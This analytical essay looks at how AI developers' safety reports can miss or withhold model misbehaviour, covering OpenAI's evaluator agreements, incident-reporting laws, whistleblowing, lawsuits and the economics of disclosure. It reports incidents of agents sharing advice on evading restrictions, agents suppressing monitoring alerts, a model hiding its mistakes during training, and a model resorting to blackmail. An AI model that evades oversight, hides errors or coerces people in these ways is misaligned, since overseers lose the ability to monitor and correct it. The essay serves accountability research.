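In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI said the access will let assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

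*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the agreements at length. They concern different reasons why a behaviour might be missing from a safety report. Transluce will spend about six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which could reveal behaviours that no test covers. METR will look for misalignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour), including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run and read training transcripts and monitoring records, so it could find both behaviours that tests did not elicit and behaviours that occurred but went unnoticed. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could work covertly against the company and whether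 anyone would detect it. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms are least helpful for unreported behaviours. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team saw a behaviour in March and that the model's system card left it out. If no document supports her account and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what she said. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publicly disclose its results on models that OpenAI keeps internal, and no system card covers those models.

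Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff some assessors speak to and, in many cases, approve research team members. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) thezvi considers the four assessors good choices and the work valuable, but points out that they can't access OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. His criticism is fair if the arrangement is judged by Altman's promise. Old messages are also where an assessor would expect to find evidence that staff knew about a behaviour before a card came out. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is better suited to finding this out, because METR may speak to employees who are free to share confidential information.

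### What STREAM asks developers to report

Some of the difficulty in classifying an omission would go away if developers described their tests properly. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, asks for the following about each test of chemical or biological capability:

- what ability the test measures, how that ability could lead to harm, and a sample question with its answer;
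- how many questions there are and how people or software grade the answers;
- which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and what it did to bring out the model's full ability;
- the scores, with their uncertainty, and how human experts or novices did on the same test;
- what the developer concluded and what result would have changed its mind.

The sample question helps most in distinguishing untested behaviours from unelicited ones. If the bookkeeping developer printed a short written question with no files attached, the accountant would know that this test could not have shown a forged receipt. If the card listed every test and they were all like that, the behaviour would be untested. If one test involved long jobs with missing receipts, she could check the account of elicitation to see how hard the developer had tried to bring out the behaviour. Details of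 the grading would show what the grader looked for, which would help her judge whether a behaviour could have gone unnoticed.

STREAM is voluntary, and this version covers only chemistry and biology, though its questions aren't specific to those subjects. A developer could follow the standard perfectly for the tests it reports and leave out others, so STREAM can't expose an unreported behaviour unless the developer chooses to include the test that revealed it.

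### Incident-reporting laws

Laws can compel a developer to report, but the existing ones mostly concern severe harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

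| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware | EU AI Office and national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |
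| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | Office within the Department of Financial Services |

None of these reports goes directly to the public. The reporting deadlines also start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident or determines that one has happened, so they do nothing to reveal untested, unelicited or unnoticed behaviours.

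SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. These requirements could expose untested behaviours, because outsiders can compare the published assessments with the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has tried this. It alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but has not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

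OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet the California requirement, does list loss of control as a risk and says that OpenAI estimates its severity and probability. It also calls most of its risk levels for loss of control "exploratory". Even if the Midas Project is right, OpenAI may have done the assessment and not published it. But unlike a gap in a voluntary report, a complaint under SB 53 can lead to an official answer.

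SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In principle, that could cover a finding buried in the body of a developer's report if the summary gave the opposite impression. It would not cover statements about a bookkeeping model that forges receipts, because the law, which OpenAI's framework follows, sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

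### Whether the laws covered the wiki incident

US transparency law probably did not require OpenAI to report the wiki incident. New York's act was not yet in force. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and no one has reported any of these in this case.

The remaining kind of reportable incident is a closer match. It involves a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this. OpenAI's agents exchanged advice on the wiki about getting round the company's restrictions while doing ordinary research tasks. But the behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that large numbers of agents coordinating against restrictions met that requirement, particularly after the Hugging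 Face attack. OpenAI could reply that the agents were sharing answers to web research questions. OpenAI also makes the initial decision on whether to report. Its framework says the company analyses each incident to determine whether it meets the legal criteria.

The European rules are not much clearer. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that a dormant wiki filled with agents' posts does not clearly count as either a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm. OpenAI still reported it to the European Commission. The company may have thought the code applied, or it may have reported voluntarily.

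*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime. To cover a case like the wiki, the regime would need a trigger based on what the model did, such as acting outside its authorised limits on someone else's systems, because a trigger based on damage would miss such a case.

### Whistleblowers and lawsuits

Staff who know about an unreported behaviour can bring evidence of danger to people outside the developer. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection applies to people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of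 critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across the wiki posts by chance might not qualify. It also does not clearly cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. New York's act has no whistleblower section of its own.

These limits matter because OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside safety collaboration. He takes no firm view on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they may deter others from talking to assessors. That seems likely whether or not they were justified.

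A court can order a company to produce documents that it has not shown to any evaluator. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes claims under consumer protection and public nuisance law, neither of which is specific to AI, including a claim that OpenAI misled consumers about how safely it tests its models. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. If the case reaches the stage where the two sides exchange evidence, it could show when staff learned of particular behaviours, which would distinguish behaviours the company noticed but did not report from those it did not notice.

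The state says it has obtained little so far. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address misaligned activity and would keep sharing information with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

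### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI's own reporting rules, published on 16 September, have a much lower threshold than the laws. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* gives the company's definition of misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, which would include both the wiki posts and a forged receipt. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

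| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, for example because OpenAI may have to notify third parties | No fixed limit |

The cases that interest outsiders most therefore have no deadline. OpenAI says it would have put the Hugging Face attack on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The wiki incident might well have gone there too, since it involved someone else's website. The rules allow OpenAI to issue an early notice in such cases, but it doesn't have to.

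OpenAI also decides which cases qualify. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders determine whether a flagged case needs further investigation. The company says it will err on the side of transparency and wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Until those criteria exist, an outsider can't show that OpenAI has broken the rules by leaving a case out.

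The new framework is still an improvement. OpenAI concedes in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and that it often held findings back until it could report several together or include them in a system card. Each report under the framework covers what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour.

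The discovery dates, which Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists for several of the first six reports, are especially useful. OpenAI discovered on 9 July that GPT-5.6 Sol had been adding instructions to hide mistakes during training, and published the model's full system card the same day. By OpenAI's account, the behaviour was unnoticed when the preview card came out on 26 June. Whether it was unnoticed or unreported in the full card depends on whether the discovery came before publication that day. The card was presumably already finished, so "unnoticed" is the fairer label. But OpenAI could have amended the card the following week, and readers did not learn about the behaviour for another 69 days. Under the new target for minor investigations, the report would have been due on 27 July.

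Other cases took longer to be disclosed. On 25 May, OpenAI discovered that a model had uploaded a file about the sizes of lakes, apparently the October 2025 upload. If so, OpenAI had known about it for three months when it published its August technical report. In that case, the report's entry on the earliest file written to an external platform is accurate only if it was limited to activity connected with the Hugging Face attack.

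All these dates come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has checked them. They cover an initial set of six cases. Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents, but it and OpenAI may be counting different things.

OpenAI has continued to disclose problems since September. The Associated Press mentions an early October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. The AP does not say whether either problem went through the new framework, so these disclosures can't show whether OpenAI is meeting its targets. A public list of flagged cases, with each one's track and date but no other details, would let outsiders check.

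### What each mechanism can expose

| Mechanism | Causes it could expose | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot | Unnoticed, by showing weaknesses in monitoring | Which behaviours escaped, and most of the findings |
| Outside investigation with a redaction statement | Unnoticed and unreported, within the agreed scope | Anything outside the scope |
| Written assurances | Unreported, if the evaluator asks the right question and the answer is honest | Unnoticed, and whatever nobody asks about |
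| OpenAI's November assessments | Untested, unelicited and unnoticed | Much that is unreported, because assessors need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what staff tell them |
| STREAM | Untested and unelicited, in chemistry and biology; sometimes unnoticed, through grading details | Unreported, if the developer omits the test |
| Incident-reporting laws | Unreported, but only to authorities and only for severe incidents | Untested, unelicited and unnoticed, and anything below the legal threshold |
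| SB 53's publication duties | Untested, and buried if a summary is misleading, for catastrophic risks | Ordinary misbehaviour of any cause |
| Whistleblowers | Unreported | Whatever staff have not noticed or the law does not protect them for disclosing |
| Lawsuits and subpoenas | Unreported and unnoticed, by showing who knew what and when | Cases that never reach court, and documents the company does not produce |
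| OpenAI's framework | Unreported, and unnoticed once staff discover the behaviour | Cases OpenAI decides not to publish or keeps under investigation |

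## What each cause implies for relying on developers' warnings

Most readers of a system card will never see an evaluator's private report or a court file, and the card itself does not mention most behaviours. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which sellers know more about their goods than buyers do and can choose what to disclose.

### What readers can infer from silence

Suppose a seller offers closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) assumes that the seller knows how many apples are in each box and can label it at no cost. The label can be vague but not false. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean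 exactly six. A seller who expects buyers to think this way does best to state the exact number, even when it is low.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data on a product and can conceal but not misreport them. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so he discloses everything.

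Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 disclose their grades, observers will expect a silent student to have 2.9, the average of the rest. Everyone above 2.9 then gains by disclosing, which lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45. This repeats until all but the lowest-graded students disclose.

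By this reasoning, anyone reading a card that doesn't mention forged receipts should assume the worst, but only if they know that the developer knows whether the behaviour occurs.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would affect their firm's share price but not its earnings. As Smith explains, one of Dye's answers is that a manager may have no information and cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and appear uninformed.

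We can calculate how much bad news developers can hide in this way. Suppose the news about an AI model falls on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally likely. The developer learns the news with probability *p*. Readers know *p*, but not whether the developer has learned the news. An informed developer can publish the news with proof or stay silent, and an uninformed one can only stay silent. Every developer wants readers to think as well of its model as possible.

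Let *T* be the value readers assign to a model whose developer is silent. An informed developer gains by publishing if its news is above *T* and by staying silent if it is below. Two groups are therefore silent. Uninformed developers are a share 1 − *p* of all developers, and the news they are missing averages 1/2. Informed developers with news below *T* are a share *pT*, and their news averages *T*/2. If readers reason correctly, *T* equals the average over both groups:

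*T* = [(1 − *p*)(1/2) + *pT*(*T*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *pT*]

Multiplying out gives *pT*² + 2(1 − *p*)*T* − (1 − *p*) = 0. The positive solution is

*T* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

If *p* is 0.75, then √(1 − *p*) is 0.5 and *T* is 1/3, so informed developers hide the worst third of the news. If *p* is 0.96, they hide only the worst sixth.

| Chance that the developer is informed | News it hides if informed | Share of developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding bad news |
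|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Worst 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | Worst 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.96 | Worst 17% | 20% | 80% |

As developers learn more about their models' behaviour, they can hide less bad news, but each remaining omission from their reports becomes more suspicious. A developer with something to hide therefore benefits if readers don't know how much testing it does.

A cost of publishing also stops unravelling, even when readers know that the developer is informed. In another version of the theory that Smith presents, the developer publishes only if the news is better than readers' estimate of a silent developer's model by at least the cost *c*. On the same scale, this gives *T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. If publishing costs the developer the equivalent of 0.1, perhaps because it invites lawsuits or reveals trade secrets, the developer withholds the worst fifth of the news.

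### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

In Dye's theory, chance determines whether a manager is informed, whereas AI developers decide which tests to run. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) let the seller decide whether to test and found, paradoxically, that sellers will avoid testing only if disclosure is mandatory.

Without a disclosure law, a seller that hasn't tested its product can't prove that it hasn't. Buyers suspect it of hiding bad results, so it may as well test and publish. If a law requires sellers to publish whatever they find, buyers can take silence to mean that the seller has no results, and they will assume average quality. A seller that doesn't want to risk a bad result can then skip the test. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects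 because it would have to disclose the findings.

If a law required the bookkeeping developer to publish every test result, the developer could respond by cancelling its test on long jobs. Existing incident-reporting laws create a similar incentive not to test, because their deadlines start only when the developer knows of an incident. The incentive is probably weaker in practice, since developers also need tests to improve their products, and customers may discover the forged receipts anyway. A law could remove much of this incentive by requiring developers to run particular tests and publish the results.

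Developers might also choose tests that reveal less. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who choose both the test and what to disclose, and concluded that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. An AI developer that reports only that its model stayed below a danger threshold is publishing a pass/fail result, so readers don't learn how close the model came to the threshold.

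### Where AI developers don't fit the theory

In Grossman's theory, buyers can see that a label is missing. But readers of a system card have no list of everything a model might do, so someone who has never thought of forged receipts won't notice that the card doesn't mention them. The theory fits better when a developer stops reporting a test that appeared in its earlier cards, because readers then know what is missing and that the developer can measure it.

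Proof is also harder to provide. Milgrom assumes that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no reader of a system card can do. Even ordinary safety claims can be difficult to check. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. About a quarter had no fields specifically about safety, and the safety sections that did exist were often general disclaimers with no description of how the model was tested. The largest companies' cards give more detail than most of these. But if a careful developer can't easily prove its good results, readers can't distinguish it from a careless one, and unravelling never starts.

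Readers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. The senders mostly withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Readers of system cards get little feedback because most omissions never come to light.

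A developer's disclosure can also affect how the public sees its rivals. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others. AI developers are in a similar position when their models share a fault, since the first to describe it may make customers wary of all such products. But a developer that expects rivals' models to do worse has a reason to publish a test that anyone can run.

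In all these theories, developers with sufficiently bad news keep quiet unless readers' scepticism forces them to disclose it. But Smith notes that company managers disclose bad news more often than the theory can explain. Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear being sued for keeping quiet, and AI developers have both motives.

### Multiplying the five steps

Five steps must succeed before a reader learns of a behaviour, and the first three determine whether the AI developer knows about it. Suppose their chances of success, in order, are 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

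0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.16

| Step | Chance | Behaviours lost, out of 100 | Behaviours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable test exists | 0.7 | 30 untested | 70 |
| The test brings out the behaviour | 0.6 | 28 unelicited | 42 |
| Somebody notices it | 0.8 | 8 unnoticed | 34 |
| The developer reports it | 0.7 | 10 unreported | 24 |
| Readers see the report | 0.7 | 7 buried | 16 |

Only about 16 percent of the model's misbehaviours reach readers. If the developer reported everything its staff noticed, the share would rise to about 24 percent. Perfect elicitation would raise it slightly more, to about 27 percent. Even if the developer reported everything it knew in a summary that every reader saw, it would warn the public about only about a third of the misbehaviours, because its staff would not know about the rest.

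Multiplying the chances is valid only if each one is calculated from the behaviours that passed the earlier steps. The 0.7 for reporting, for example, must be the share of noticed behaviours that the developer reports. If each chance is an average over all behaviours, the product can be badly wrong, because a behaviour that passes one step is often more likely to pass the next.

For instance, suppose half of all behaviours are obvious and have a 0.9 chance at every step, while the other half are subtle and have chances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. The average chance at each step is the same as in the table. Overall, 31 percent of behaviours now reach readers, nearly twice the product of the averages, but that includes 59 percent of the obvious behaviours and fewer than 3 percent of the subtle ones.

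The steps also depend on each other because the same company controls most of them. A rushed launch leaves less time to design tests, run them, read the transcripts and write a clear summary. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, points out that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities to meet regulatory standards. It gives this as a structural reason why major AI companies might invest too little in finding hidden capabilities. Such an incentive could make testing, elicitation and reporting all less likely.

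Improving one step can make another worse, as Matthews and Postlewaite's result suggests. Suppose a law forces the developer to report everything it notices, and the developer responds by testing less, which lowers the chance of a suitable test from 0.7 to 0.5. About 17 percent of behaviours then reach readers, almost the same as before the law. If the chance of a suitable test fell below 0.49, readers would be worse off than without the law.

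### What each cause shows about the developer

An *untested* behaviour shows a gap in the developer's testing. The gap reflects badly on the developer's competence if the behaviour was foreseeable. It reflects badly on the developer's candour only if the developer avoided the test for fear of the result, or gave readers the impression that it had tested more than it had. Readers also can't take the developer's silence as reassurance about anything else that only the missing test could have shown. If the bookkeeping developer never tested long jobs, its silence about deleted files in long jobs is no evidence that the system doesn't delete them, though its results on short questions are unaffected.

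Developers can remedy gaps in testing by listing what they did not test and letting outsiders test it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests giving outside evaluators non-public information about a model. Even a rough account of what the training data covered and excluded would help them guess which dangerous abilities the model may have learned. But more testing before launch won't find everything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover unexpected tendencies only after a system is in use, so developers also need to keep looking after launch and update the safety report.

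An *unelicited* behaviour gives readers no reason to doubt the developer's honesty unless the developer chose a weak test on purpose. How much it should make them doubt the developer's competence depends on why the test missed the behaviour. If the behaviour is rare and the test missed it by chance, readers have little reason to doubt the developer's other results, as long as the developer stated the number of trials. If the behaviour appears only when the model has a common tool that the testers left out, readers have reason to doubt every clean result obtained without that tool.

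The remedy is stronger elicitation, preferably by several groups. *Expanding External Access* suggests that developers give evaluators at least the system prompt and details of what the model can do in its product, because the software around a model can change its performance significantly. The Singapore Consensus warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share, so some of this work will have to stay private.

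When a behaviour goes *unnoticed*, the developer's tests or logs recorded it but the developer missed it. That is a failure of competence, and also of candour if the company avoided looking so that it would have nothing to report. Readers should give less weight to the developer's silence about anything else that the same graders, monitors or reviewers would have had to catch. The records often still exist, so the developer can restore confidence by searching them again. When Anthropic widened its search of old transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet, it gave readers better reason to believe that there were no other serious incidents of that kind. Such a search only helps readers if the developer says what it searched for as well as what it found.

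An *unreported* behaviour is the only one of the five that always involves a company knowing something and not passing it on, whether deliberately or not. Whether it counts against the developer's candour depends on the reason. A developer that withholds a dangerous biological finding from the public but gives it to a government institute has not been deceptive. An unreported behaviour is also evidence of competence, because somebody had to discover it. If a developer has left out one finding, readers should be most suspicious of its silence on other matters where the same reason for keeping quiet would apply.

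For unreported behaviours, somebody outside the company needs access to the evidence and the right to publish it, because better tests don't help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer has a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. OpenAI's agreements with its assessors fall short of this in some respects, such as what the assessors may publish from conversations with staff. The paper also considers keeping the findings private, which may make developers more willing to let assessors in. But outsiders then can't judge the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix the problems the assessors found.

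A *buried* behaviour doesn't count against the developer's competence, and any lack of candour is in the summary. Readers should therefore give little weight to a behaviour's absence from the developer's summaries, but they can give somewhat more weight to its absence from the body of the cards, because a company that prints an unflattering result on page 130 has shown that it doesn't simply delete such results.

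In Milgrom's theory, a salesman whose buyer can take in only a few pieces of data shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that everything else is no better than the worst item shown. Someone who reads only a card's summary could make the same assumption about the rest of the card. It would be better if the summary listed every measure on which the new model did significantly worse than the old one. The list would have to cover the same tests from one model to the next, because a developer could otherwise pick the measures that suit it. McCaslin and colleagues name selective testing and disclosure among the problems with current reports.

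### Whether a record of candour makes silence reassuring

Defenders of AI developers can point out that the companies often publish embarrassing findings, such as Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. They can argue that a company that admits this would admit other problems too, so readers can be reassured when it reports none. This argument depends on three premises: that developers publish embarrassing findings, that they would also publish any other problems they know of, and that they would know of any problems that exist.

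Some developers publish embarrassing findings, including in several of the cards discussed in earlier sections, but not all developers are as open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that AI companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. Of the companies it compares, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed any evaluation of how well their safeguards work.

It is less certain that a developer with this record would publish everything else it knows. The Next Web points out that OpenAI admitted at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model sometimes tries to evade human oversight, but had not disclosed the wiki incident, in which agents got round its restrictions. The Next Web believes the general admission did OpenAI no harm, while disclosing the specific incident would have. This understates the harm of the general admission, since few companies want to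 say this about a new product, but the comparison does show that the admissions developers publish may be the less damaging ones.

A good record can also give a developer a reason to deceive later. Dranove and Jin describe research in which certifiers, such as bond-rating agencies, build a reputation for accuracy and then exploit it. Buyers are slow to notice because manipulation takes a long time to distinguish from honest error. There is no evidence that any AI developer has planned this, but a good record from years when little was at stake is weaker evidence of what a company will do when a launch worth billions depends on what it reports.

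Even a candid developer can report only what it knows, and this is the weakest point in the argument for relying on its warnings. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model forges receipts, then finds that the model's card doesn't mention it. Let *L* be the chance that the developer learns of the forgery if the model does forge receipts, and *R* the chance that the developer reports the forgery once it knows. The probability that the card doesn't mention forgery is then 1 − *LR* if the model forges receipts and 1 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model forges receipts is now (1 − *LR*)/(2 − *LR*).

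| Chance that the developer reports what it knows | If it had a 34% chance of learning of the forgery | If it had a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 9% |
| 70% | 43% | 27% |
| 40% | 46% | 39% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

The 34 percent in the middle column comes from the assumed chances for the first three steps. With those chances, a developer's silence gives readers little reassurance, because even perfect candour lowers the probability of forgery only from 50 to 40 percent. Candour matters much more if the developer has tested long jobs thoroughly and read the transcripts. The argument therefore works for a developer that is both candid and well informed about the particular behaviour, but such a developer could reassure readers better by publishing the clean result.

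### Whether one withheld case makes every silence suspect

Critics sometimes argue that because OpenAI knew about the wiki incident and did not tell the public, nobody should trust its silence about anything. This argument depends on two disputable assumptions, that a single withheld case shows a general habit of withholding and that such a habit makes every silence suspect.

A single withheld finding is real evidence that a developer habitually withholds them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 percent of developers are candid and withhold one in ten of the embarrassing findings they know of, while the other 20 percent are secretive and withhold six in ten. When a withheld finding comes to light, the probability that its developer is candid falls from 80 to 40 percent. The share of embarrassing findings that readers should expect the developer to withhold doubles, from 20 to 40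 percent.

But the findings that the developer did publish are evidence too. If it has also volunteered three embarrassing findings, each one multiplies the odds of candour by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and the probability that it is candid rises to 88 percent, higher than at the start. This calculation probably overestimates the developer's candour, because outsiders see every finding it publishes but only a few of those it withholds, and it might publish minor findings while withholding serious ones. Three published findings about sycophancy shouldn't offset a concealed attack on another company. A finding that one team forgot to pass on is also weaker evidence about the company's habits than one that executives decided to suppress.

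A habit of withholding is a weaker reason to suspect every silence, because a company can't withhold what it doesn't know. In the table above, if a withheld case leads readers to lower their estimate of the chance of reporting from 70 to 40 percent, the probability that the model forges receipts rises only from 43 to 46 percent for the poorly informed developer, but from 27 to 39 percent for the well-informed one. When readers learn that a company has concealed something, their suspicion should therefore increase most about the subjects it knows best.

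They should also consider whether the company had the same reason not to report a behaviour. OpenAI says it had no standard for disclosing misalignment that fell short of a security incident. If that is true, the same reason applies to any other misbehaviour its staff saw during training before September 2026, so its silence about such behaviour in that period is weak evidence that there was none. This reason is much less relevant to how often OpenAI's models stereotype people by their names, which the company has tested for and reported at launch.
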